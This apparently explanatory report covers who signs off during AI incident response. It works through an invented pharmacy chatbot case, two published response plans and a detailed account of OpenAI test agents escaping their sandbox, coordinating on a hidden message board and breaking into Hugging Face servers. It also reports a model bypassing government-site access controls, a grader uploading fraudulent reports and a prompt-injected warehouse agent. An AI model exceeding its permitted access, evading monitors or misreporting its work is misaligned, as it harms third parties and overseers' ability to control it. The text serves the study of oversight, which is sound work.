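# Human oversight and accountability in resolving AI incidents: who signs off and what makes review meaningful

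## What an AI incident is and which decisions people sign

Human oversight of AI incidents is the practice of having named people decide what happens after an AI system causes harm or nearly does. They decide whether to stop the system, whom to tell, whether a repair works and when the system may run again. The practice borrows heavily from computer security, where teams have run incident response for decades. Its basic tool is the sign-off, a recorded decision by a named person or body that a step may go ahead. A signature proves that somebody approved the step, but it doesn't prove that they saw the evidence, understood it or could have refused. Many disputes about oversight are about whether those conditions were met.

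### Incidents, near misses and serious incidents

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or comes close to it. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, collects "harms or near harms". *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits the term "incident" to events that lead to actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard".

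A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not, as when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a pharmacist catches it. The OECD would classify this as a hazard, a broader category that also includes known weaknesses that nobody has yet encountered in practice.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must be serious and must have happened, but the malfunction can be ordinary. The examples in the European Commission's draft guidance include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and downtime, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious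 Incident Guidance*.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions of an AI incident now in force and shows how far they diverge. SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Such an event counts even if nobody is hurt. New York has adopted the same definition. A company could therefore have to report an event in California that would not count as a serious incident under EU law.

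### How many there are

The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, the latest full year, up from 233 in 2024. These figures appear in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Until 2022, the annual count stayed under 100.

That 55 per cent rise may overstate the increase in harm. Editors at the database check submissions by hand, which keeps the quality of records high but slows additions, and English-language media and prominent cases dominate the material. The OECD's monitor, which automatically gathers news reports in many languages, picked up 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 148 new entries between May and July 2026 and warned readers not to treat clusters among them as a measure of how often harm occurs. Some of the entries concern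 events several years old. A large group from Kosovo exists because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched back through the local press for more.

Companies see far more incidents inside their own systems than the public does. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers. Most had no known effect in the outside world. The figure is second-hand and isn't comparable with 362, because the two measure different things. Still, it suggests that near misses mostly stay out of public view. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

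### One incident from alert to closure

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain has a chat assistant on its website. The chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The language model comes from a provider, the company that developed it and put it on the market, and a smaller vendor supplies the chat software around it. A customer tells a branch pharmacist that the assistant advised her to take two cold remedies together. She had not taken them, but both contain paracetamol and the combined dose would have been dangerous.

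After that alert, five decisions may need a signature: how severe the incident is, whether to stop the system, whom to notify, when to restore service, and when to close the case.

No automatic alarm had gone off at the chain, which is fairly common. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

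The duty manager has to settle **severity** with very little information. On the known facts this is a near miss involving one customer, but the assistant holds thousands of conversations a day and nobody has read the others. Microsoft's advice to security teams treats severity as a judgement about who suffers and how, since wrong medical information and a wrong trivia answer may be the same technical failure. One available scale, MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 kinds of harm with five levels each, from Negligible to Catastrophic. But it is used to grade incidents from published reports, and the duty manager must grade this one before anyone has written a report.

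The label given to an incident affects who gets called in, how much evidence a restart will need and, under the AI Act, whether the authorities must be told within two days or fifteen. Incidents are sometimes labelled very late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had marked two of the four as "critical". All four dated from June 2026, but the company did not learn of three of them until August or September.

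**Stopping** can be total or partial. The chain could take the assistant offline, block questions about medicines, or pass those questions to staff. Microsoft advises containing the harm first and investigating at the same time, because a model can produce thousands of bad answers before a human reviewer sees one. It also considers a needless alarm a minor problem compared with a late one. Acting this quickly requires someone on duty with decision rights, which determine who may stop a system, approve its restart or close an incident. The chain can switch off its own assistant, but only the provider can withdraw the model from every other pharmacy that uses it.

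The duty manager blocks medicine questions at ten o'clock. Engineers then find that the provider updated the model on Sunday evening and that the vendor reloaded the library of product leaflets the same night. Either change, or the two together, could be the cause. The chain deletes chat logs after 24 hours to protect its customers' privacy, so the conversations from the first night are gone. Microsoft describes this conflict between privacy and investigation and advises organisations to settle it before an incident.

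The missing logs make **notifying others** harder. The chain can identify 31 customers who received the dangerous advice, and it knows there were more. It can write to the 31, or put a warning on the front page of its website and alarm everybody. The chain also needs to tell the provider, whose other customers may have the same fault, and a regulator may have a legal right to know.

Rules answer only some of these questions. After an incident involving AI agents and a German wiki, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the EU code of practice OpenAI had signed set deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The wiki incident didn't fit cleanly into either category. When the rules don't clearly cover an incident, the company largely decides for itself who finds out. OpenAI has since set out a voluntary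 procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports on its models' behaviour.

On Thursday the vendor announces that it has added a filter and corrected the leaflet library, and it asks the chain to sign for **restoring service**, which means putting a stopped or restricted system back into operation. This decision probably attracts the most pressure of the five. The telephone queues are long, the vendor is confident, and the fault has not recurred since Tuesday, though that is to be expected while the assistant is refusing all questions about medicines. The head of digital services lets one customer in twenty ask about medicines again, with a pharmacist reading every transcript, and widens access a week later.

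Three weeks later, somebody proposes closing the incident. Closure ends the extra monitoring, sends people back to their usual work and settles the official account of what happened. There is no agreed standard for when to close an incident. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the European Commission's reporting template includes an entry for an incident's end date without defining it, so one company may enter the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped. They also leave open whether a recurrence of the same failure is a new incident. A careful closure of the pharmacy case would record that some customers never received a warning, that the cause could still be either of two changes or both, and who will watch for the fault's return.

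### Why replaying the fault proves little

With conventional software, an engineer reproduces a failure by rerunning the input that caused it, then fixes the code and repeats the test. The same input gives the same output, so a clean result is good evidence that the fix worked. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer now and a dangerous one an hour later.

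Some arithmetic shows what this does to the person signing for a restart. Suppose the assistant gives the dangerous advice in one out of every 200 conversations about cold remedies. If the vendor has repaired nothing at all, a single replay will still look fine 99.5 per cent of the time. In general, a fault that appears with probability $p$ will escape $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. To push that below 5 per cent for a fault of one in 200, the vendor needs 598 clean replays:

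$$(1-0.005)^{598} \approx 0.05$$

Even those 598 replays cover only questions like the ones in the test. They would also miss a rarer fault, one that occurs in 1 of every 5,000 conversations, almost nine times out of ten. At 10,000 such conversations a day, that fault would produce two dangerous answers a day on average.

The cause is also hard to pin down. Harmful behaviour may come from the training data, later fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use), documents the system looks up, the customer's wording, or a mixture of these. Microsoft acknowledges that an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect, and it tells teams not to wait for certainty before acting. It makes its own repairs in stages. Teams block known bad inputs within the first hour, look for wider patterns over the next day, and then change the model or its classifiers, which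 takes longer. Each stage needs a period of monitoring, with tests under varied conditions. Microsoft gives no figures on how well this works, but the reasoning is sound.

A pharmacy chain is in a weaker position than Microsoft because it has no access to the model's training, and the filter it is asked to approve may leave the fault in the model. So the head of digital services cannot truthfully sign a statement that the problem is fixed. The evidence might support a statement that the remaining rate of bad answers is probably below some figure, that this figure is tolerable for advice about medicines, and that somebody will stop the assistant again if monitoring shows otherwise.

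### Approving, investigating and answering for the result

Three people in the pharmacy case have roles that are easy to confuse. An engineer investigates to establish what happened and what the repair does. The head of digital services decides whether the evidence is good enough to approve a restart. The chief executive answers for the result to customers, regulators and perhaps a court.

The two jobs require different skills. Microsoft wants a single incident commander with clear authority who draws on specialists and need not be the top technical expert. An investigator does need technical expertise, and also some distance from the repair, because an engineer who certifies the filter she wrote is evaluating her own work. Small companies often cannot afford to separate the two jobs, and perhaps nobody should try to in the first hour of an emergency.

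Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. It is broader than legal liability, and Stanford HAI's definition also includes operational ownership, decision rights and escalation routes. Stanford HAI also reports that ownership of AI systems is often poorly specified, leaving it unclear whether the company that develops a system or the customer that buys it should answer for it. Vincze (2026) argues in *Who's in control of your business?* that leaders remain accountable for how their organisations use AI, and that blaming a vendor is no defence. This is persuasive as an ethical position but too simple as a description of the law, because statutes and contracts divide duties between providers and deployers in some detail.

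Problems arise when a company treats one role as a substitute for another. A manager's signature on a restart form does not mean that anyone investigated the incident. It also does not make the manager the right person to blame if the restart would have gone ahead regardless of what she wrote.

### A working test of meaningful review

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has information independent of whoever wants the approval, enough time to examine it, the competence to understand it, and the authority to refuse or otherwise change the outcome. There should also be a record of the reviewer's reasons. Where these conditions are missing, review is likely to become rubber-stamping, or routine approval without an examination that could have led to refusal.

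Vincze calls a reviewer without time, training or authority "accountability theater". He states the test for meaningful review clearly, but his article is opinion rather than evidence, and he runs a firm that sells AI governance services.

Independent information deserves more attention than it usually gets, because AI systems now produce much of what reviewers read. In one of the incidents Forlini describes, an OpenAI model got past access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model, which OpenAI used as an automated grader, did not consistently flag this as a problem. In another case, on 6 October 2026, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Anyone who signed off based only on the graders' output would have reviewed very little. At the pharmacy chain, independent information would mean having raw transcripts and test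 questions written by the chain's own pharmacists, in addition to the vendor's summary.

Whether reviewers have enough time and competence depends partly on how many alerts they face. Sidhu and colleagues warn that as monitoring systems grow, people must sort and check more alerts, and tired reviewers are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, without adequate checking. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. If the head of digital services says no, the assistant must stay restricted, and her job must not depend on her saying yes. Finally, Vincze asks for a record of who reviewed what, on what evidence, and how they resolved any problems. Such a record doesn't make a review good, but it lets someone else assess the review later.

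The test covers only the conditions of a review, so a reviewer who has all five can still be careless or wrong. A low refusal rate is weak evidence of how well someone reviews, since a reviewer who never refuses may be approving proposals without scrutiny or may have colleagues who bring only sound ones. The test is also less demanding than the broader idea of meaningful human control, under which a system's behaviour should respond to human reasons and be traceable to people who can answer for it.

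The five decisions do not all need the same depth of review. If the duty manager had needed to satisfy every condition before blocking medicine questions, the assistant would have kept advising customers in the meantime. One person should be able to order a stop on limited evidence. The full test is mainly for restoration and closure, where a mistaken approval exposes customers to the fault again or removes the people watching for it.

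## Two published response plans: who signs at each stage

In the pharmacy case, a duty manager could block questions at ten o'clock and a head of digital services could approve the restart. Companies normally settle who can make such decisions beforehand, in an incident response plan, and two organisations have published model plans for AI incidents. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* in October 2025. The Japan AI Safety Institute followed in January 2026 with its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response*, in which AI-IRS stands for "AI Incident Response System". Both build on the same older guidance for ordinary information systems, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

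Documents like these are good evidence of who was meant to do what, but not of whether people keep to those roles during an incident. To check that, an outsider would need call logs, signed approvals or the results of drills. The coalition recommends quarterly discussions of attack scenarios and full-team simulations that test escalation, though it doesn't say how often to run the simulations. A company that kept the results could offer them as evidence. The institute calls its text a conceptual framework, and its three worked scenarios are hypothetical.

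### A responsibility chart and a reading guide

The coalition assigns decisions with a responsibility chart, which managers usually call a RACI chart after its four letters. Rows list activities and columns list roles. The responsible person (R) does the work. The accountable person (A) is the "ultimate authority and decision-maker". People marked C are consulted for their expertise, and people marked I are informed. The coalition offers this chart as an example for each organisation to adapt:

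| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | A | R | I | I |
| Technical investigation | C | A and R | I | I |
| Take the model offline | A | R | C | I |
| External communications | C | I | A | R |
| Post-mortem report | A | R | C | C |

Each row has exactly one A, as is usual, because two people with the final say can each assume that the other is deciding. The A therefore gives one person both the right to approve a step and the duty to answer for it. Authority is one condition of meaningful review, but the chart doesn't cover the others, such as what evidence the incident commander must see or how much time she has to read it.

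Two rows also leave people reviewing their own work. The engineer carries out the investigation and answers for it, with the commander only consulted. The same engineer then writes the post-mortem report, and the commander who ran the response approves it. A larger company could assign the post-mortem to somebody who had no part in the incident.

A second chart covers the upkeep of playbooks, the step-by-step scripts for particular kinds of incident. Security staff assign the severity, impact and priority scores, which software can use to sort alerts, but product managers have the final say over them. Product managers know how an outage affects customers, but they also have the most to lose from a high score. Two of the chart's eight rows have no A, including the one for connecting playbooks to the software that runs them automatically.

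The Japanese book ends with a "Confirmation Flow for CAIO", meaning the chief AI officer. The title suggests an approval procedure, but the flow is closer to a reading guide. It puts five yes-or-no questions to the officer:

1. Do you understand how AI risks affect your business?
2. Do you recognise the need to monitor and control AI?
3. Do you understand the value of responding across the whole supply chain?
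4. Do you recognise the need to give incident response resources?
5. Have you envisioned a response posture that includes your suppliers?

Answering "no" to a question sends the officer to the relevant chapter, while answering "yes" to all five leads to full consideration of adopting the AI-IRS concept. None of the questions concerns a live incident, and an officer could answer them all without naming anyone authorized to switch a system off. The completed page would therefore be very weak evidence of executive oversight.

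### Declaring an incident and stopping the system

Under the coalition's chart, an engineer assembles the case for declaring an incident, and the incident commander decides whether to declare one. Alerts may come from monitoring software, staff, customers or vendors. The coalition tells organisations to define authorities and decision thresholds in advance, but lets them choose the thresholds.

The commander also decides whether to take the model offline. The chart has no separate row for smaller measures, such as slowing traffic, disabling one tool or returning to an earlier model, although these are often the better first step. It also marks the legal team as consulted before a shutdown. Read literally, this means the commander should speak to a lawyer while the system is still running. It would be safer to have that conversation after the shutdown.

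The coalition's sample playbooks work faster than the process in its chart because they are machine-readable, so software can run them without waiting for a person. One covers prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. If the malicious text is in an agent's own configuration, the playbook takes the agent offline, alerts the security team, logs the incident and ends, without waiting for the incident commander at any step. Not waiting is reasonable when taking an agent offline, but the playbook has no step for bringing it back.

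The Japanese design has no incident commander. The Japan AI Safety Institute defines an AI incident as behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what society or the organisation will tolerate. Applying that definition requires judgement, but the book doesn't name a person to make it. It describes an "AI as an Incident Judge", a model that infers the cause of an anomaly and decides how much of the system to contain.

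While building a system, the model's developer and the service provider record its components, including models, data and outside services, and register the containment measures the system can carry out. When behaviour looks abnormal, the judge model traces these dependencies, estimates where the fault began and selects the smallest measure that should contain it, such as disconnecting one external service. Software attached to the running system then applies the measure, and the outcome is added to the records for use in future incidents.

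The institute's argument for this rests on two properties. Observability is how well people can follow a system's state and the basis for its decisions, and controllability is how far they can limit its behaviour. An organisation that can stop a system but not observe it can't tell which part is at fault, so it tends to shut everything down. This costs more than containing only the faulty part would, and the expense probably makes managers slower to act.

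It would also rely heavily on the judge model to infer causes, which is hard even for engineers with several days to spend. The Coalition for Secure AI is more cautious. It recommends AI tools for summarising evidence but warns that attackers can target those tools too, and suggests running them in isolation. The Japanese book does call for a separate control interface, with higher privileges, that would keep working during an anomaly. This is the closest it comes to an emergency switch for people, but it doesn't specify who would have access.

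### Restoring service and closing the case

The coalition's chart has no row for restoration. The nearest instruction is in a table on recovery, where the coalition calls for "leadership approval at key recovery stages" without specifying which leaders or which stages. Elsewhere, it gives "who may push new model weights to production" as an example of a policy that organisations should set (weights are the numbers a model learns in training). A company that set this policy would have assigned part of the restart decision, though a restart may involve only a new filter or a corrected document, with no new weights.

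The coalition is much more specific about the evidence that should come before approval. Engineers look for the root cause, repair or retrain the model, and test its performance, safety and compliance. Service returns in phases under closer monitoring. The recommended checks include trying to reproduce the attack, but the coalition sets no number of attempts, so a leader could approve a restart after the attack fails just once.

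In the Japanese design, the automated loop handles recovery. One scenario concerns a business assistant that gives bad instructions because a supplier trained it on mislabelled data. In the ideal version, an AI finds the faulty data, a policy engine corrects the model and restores it to a safe state, and the response ends "before any human intervention", so nobody signs off on the restoration. People become involved later, because the institute expects organisations to be able to explain why the system acted as it did. This provides some accountability, but it isn't review in the sense used here, because nobody could have refused the restoration. The institute also proposes a shared recovery protocol as future work.

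Closure gets even less attention. The coalition calls for a blameless review within one to two weeks of "resolution", and for an owner and a deadline for every follow-up task, but it doesn't define resolution or assign anyone to declare it. An incident can therefore stay open even as its tasks are completed, or lapse when people stop attending the meetings. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026) covers only the phases from detection to recovery, so it leaves out closure.

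### A supplier's model at night

One of the Japanese scenarios shows what these gaps mean for a deployer. Company A develops a model, Company B provides a planning agent that uses it, and Company C runs the agent in its warehouse. One night the agent reads an outside report that contains hidden instructions, and it orders a shipment that nobody authorised. Company C's staff notice only after the goods have gone. When they ask for an explanation, Company A answers that its model is normal and Company B speaks of an "unexpected command". (The summary edition has the two answers the other way round, which leaves Company C no wiser.)

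Suppose, though, that a night supervisor sees the line start up and wants to stop the agent before the lorries leave.

Under the coalition's plan, she must find the incident commander because her own job is not on the chart. The chart includes no deputy and no instructions for when the commander doesn't answer. If the commander does answer, an AI engineer is responsible for the shutdown, but a company that buys its agent from a supplier may not employ one. In broad terms, the coalition makes developers and hosts of models and agents responsible for the model's robustness, its infrastructure and standard guardrails. Organisations that use the models and agents are responsible for prompts, filters in their own applications and detecting incidents.

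So Company C has to notice the problem, and it can probably cut the agent's access to the warehouse system. It needs its suppliers to repair the agent or withdraw the model, and the coalition leaves their role in an incident to contracts. If the contract with Company B includes no night contact, Company B in effect decides the overnight response by not answering the phone. Restarting in the morning is harder, because Company C's leaders must approve it and their main evidence may be Company A's assurance that nothing was wrong.

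In the institute's example of a much better night, an AI reads the agent's logs and spots the abnormal command, and a policy engine blocks the shipment while other work continues. Nobody has to wake up, and management is so reassured that it expands unmanned operation at night.

This depends on the suppliers at least as much as the coalition's plan does. Companies A and B must have recorded the system's components and kept the records current, and somebody must have registered a measure that blocks shipping orders. If that measure is missing, or the judge model classifies the order as genuine, the supervisor can see the line moving but has no assigned right to stop it. Once unmanned nights are expanded, she wouldn't be there. The scenario also doesn't specify who unblocks the shipping function or what evidence they need.

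Company C may still have to answer for the shipment. The institute cites a United Nations model law on automated contracting, a template for national legislation. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. It gives that person some protection if the other party knew, or should have known, that the action was unexpected. The institute worries that users will bear too much responsibility, since people may assume that users knew AI could behave unpredictably. It proposes better records from the whole supply chain, so that each company can show what it controlled.

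A deployer could close much of the gap by adding two rules to its own plan: the most senior person on site may cut the agent's access without consulting anyone, and only a named manager who has seen the raw logs may restore it. The second rule works only if the supply contract entitles the deployer to those logs.

Specialists seem to regard such plans as unfinished work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society, then held an expert workshop to rank what the field should do next. Incident response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The agenda's description of them stresses the complexity of AI supply chains. The agenda was published after both plans, though some interviews may have taken place earlier.

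### What organisations report doing

The nearest thing to a check against practice is a study of news coverage, *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). The study collected 9,705 records from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and listed the actions people took in response. It found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting fault eliminated nine more records. The model then sorted the remaining 6,893 into 32 kinds of response, with up to five labels for each record.

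Two people labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's labels. The researchers measured agreement between two sets of labels as the number they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. Agreement was 0.66 between the two people, and 0.76 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. The categories evidently leave room for interpretation, partly because the instructions named them without defining them. The model's labels are about as reliable as a person's, which is good enough for rough frequencies. The check did not test whether the model had found every action in an article.

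Investigation was the most common response, appearing in 42.8 per cent of the classified records from the AI Incident Database, 32.8 per cent from AIAAIC and 30.1 per cent from the OECD's monitor. These figures include cases where a company only announced that it would investigate. Courts, police, regulators or legislators acted in 33.5 to 44.6 per cent of records, depending on the database. Organisations restricted or withdrew a system, or limited its use, in 19.5 to 25.2 per cent.

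Denial appeared in only 3.3 to 4.4 per cent. This category covers companies that reject responsibility, dispute the harm or decline to act. The true share is probably higher, as Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge, because companies that stay silent or delay rarely give journalists anything to report. A company may also deny wrongdoing and still take corrective action. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI maintained that it complied with the law but disabled the service in Italy.

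Changes to oversight were fairly rare. The study's governance and oversight category includes board structure, risk management and protection for whistleblowers. Subtracting the other published totals leaves about 15 per cent of all labels for this category and technical repairs combined, so changes to oversight make up less than that. Some relevant measures, such as hiring more moderators and adding professional review, are counted under training and support, a category found in 10.8 to 16.5 per cent of records. The low figures for oversight are weak evidence of inaction, since a company that rewrites its approval rules has little reason to tell the press. Lawsuits and fines are public by nature, so they are probably over-represented.

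The study can't show whether organisations follow plans like the two above, because none of its 32 labels records who approved a restart or closed a case, and it doesn't separate promises from completed actions. Individual records sometimes give more detail. The news site CNET published AI-written articles with factual errors, and its parent company, Red Ventures, paused them. In January 2023 CNET told staff that it would stop using AI to write articles. By February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again, but the study's account doesn't identify who approved the return.

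In the Italian case, an outside authority shaped the restart. It restricted the processing of Italian users' data and gave OpenAI 20 days to report the steps it had taken. OpenAI resumed the service that spring after remedying several violations, while the authority's investigation continued. In the coalition's plan, regulators receive notifications under deadlines that vary by law, and the chart has no column for an authority that can keep a system switched off.

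## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: who let the tests continue

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this; they were looking for answers to their test questions. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble as early as May. Twice before the break-in, responders investigated what the agents were doing, and both times the tests continued afterward. This case has dated decisions to compare with a response plan, which describes who should decide at such moments.

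The dates come from OpenAI, which published a technical report on the incident and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Both describe the agents' actions closely, in places minute by minute, but are much vaguer about the people, who appear as "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders".

In the test, ExploitGym, models try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and switched off several safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Agents could still fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, which they used to post messages to each other and reach the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

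### From the first sighting to the restart

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. These two things later made the break-in possible. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom it told, and the company's timeline shows no incident until 5 July. The team may have lacked the authority to stop the runs, or it may have had the authority and seen no reason to use it. Those failures need different remedies, and OpenAI's account doesn't show which one occurred.

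On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The responders may have given that advice because ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so signs of an attack from one of its runs could easily look like the test working as intended. This is a guess, because OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. But the responders had also found agents in separate runs talking to each other through a shared company service, which the test didn't call for. Stopping the tests would also have caused little disruption, because a benchmark can be run later, whereas the pharmacy chain had customers waiting on the telephone.

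They also did not know that agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before. Responders seem to have discovered this only on 5 July. The staff apparently stopped looking once they had an explanation for the alert, but another day of investigation might have uncovered the agents' access.

OpenAI also doesn't say whose decision this was. On-call staff "advised", which suggests that somebody else received the advice and could have rejected it. If nobody else received it, the people on duty that weekend made the decision by default.

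The run went on for another week, until the agents' activity overwhelmed Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found clear evidence of an administrator-level compromise and opened a security incident. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw it had found. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

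According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response didn't know at that point that the message board existed, or why it mattered that agents were communicating. Yet on-call staff had found the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it in May. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect.

Before the restart, responders had removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths and narrowed the kinds of request that agents could make. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone relied on those failures, but they would have been weak evidence that restarting was safe. The pharmacy's replays tested for a fault that turned up at random, whereas these agents were searching for a way through, so one blocked route was little reason to think the others were blocked too.

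The repairs also did not address the agents' incentives. OpenAI restarted the same kind of test with a research model that had been partly trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on an impossible task had a strong incentive to look for help elsewhere. OpenAI established these figures only in its later investigation, though the test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible.

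Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. Neither the technical report nor the summary identifies who approved the restart. The report's wording is "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7", and the summary's is "we restarted cybersecurity evaluations".

### How OpenAI found out

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI knew, so nobody there made any decision about it. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. Somebody at the company had decided well before July where to concentrate its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused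 on internal use of its leading models and on major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity around Artifactory. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored outside the company, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. The connection became clear when the two companies compared their evidence. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

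Shutting down the models took longer than finding the cause. By 23 July staff had reported that all work using that family of research models was shut down. On 29 July OpenAI identified one more version from the family, with little traffic, and shut it down. The earlier report was presumably honest, but whoever received it was relying on an incomplete list of what was running.

### What the May plan left open

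OpenAI had a written plan throughout. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, outlines an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for detecting incidents, grading their severity, investigating them and reporting them outside the company. Monitoring software, employees, users, regulators or the press can alert OpenAI to an incident. Response teams then investigate its root cause, scope and impact, and contain it if necessary.

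The team that saw disallowed internet access in May had a way to report it, since employee escalation is one of the listed channels. OpenAI has not said whether anyone used that channel.

The framework lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. It does not specify who may stop a run or approve a restart. The framework only summarises the internal plan, which may be more detailed. But OpenAI concluded in August that it needed to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, so the internal plan was probably not clear enough either.

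OpenAI also has a separate plan for cybersecurity incidents, and it opened the 5 July incident as a security incident, which may have shaped the response. Security staff check whether an intruder still has access and whether the vulnerability has been fixed, and rebuilding a server largely settles both questions. Deciding whether the models should go back into the same test is a job for people who study model behaviour. OpenAI now accepts that incidents like this one don't always fit either category and may need several specialist teams to respond together.

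### What the outside investigators examined

After the break-in, OpenAI brought in outsiders. CrowdStrike, a security company hired to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, helped validate the key findings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, carried out their own investigation and published a report on the same day as OpenAI.

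OpenAI describes the subject of METR and Redwood's work as "model alignment issues", meaning ways the models departed from what their developers intended. The technical report similarly calls the work an assessment of model behaviour. Going by these descriptions, METR and Redwood were asked why the agents acted as they did. Why on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July would be separate questions. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents.

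The split makes some sense, because METR and Redwood specialise in models rather than company management. But it leaves OpenAI to review its own managers' decisions, for which an outside view would be most valuable. An outside investigator could have interviewed the on-call staff, read the messages sent up the management chain and found out whether anybody had objected to the restart.

OpenAI judged its staff more harshly in its summary than in the technical report published the same day. The report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have". The latter is an admission of failure, and the summary also lists weak escalation of early warnings among the causes of the incident.

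### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most specific change, announced on 18 August, covers what responders should do when they can't tell whether an alert is real. Automated monitors examine a model's activity, and when they flag something concerning, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Responders may end the experiment at once, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

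The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody can show that the alarm was mistaken. The responders of 27 June could not have shown that, because the scan was real and they had only identified its source.

The rule might not have applied that day, because it covers only the most severe alerts. A network scan might have received a lower grade, particularly from someone who knew a hacking test was in progress. When the rule applies depends largely on how OpenAI sets its severity levels, which were still under development in August. The company also says teams are "expected" to pause, but it hasn't explained what happens if they don't.

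OpenAI's rule makes three teams jointly responsible for the pause, whereas the Coalition for Secure AI's chart gives one person the final say on each decision. A research team wanting results and a security team wanting to stop the run could easily spend the half hour arguing, although the rule would then favour stopping. OpenAI was also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answered the page.

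The rule takes a lot of resources to operate. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Each false alarm also either occupies several specialists or halts a piece of research. If false alarms are frequent, responders will be under pressure to find reasons to call an alert false.

### Advice, approval and oversight

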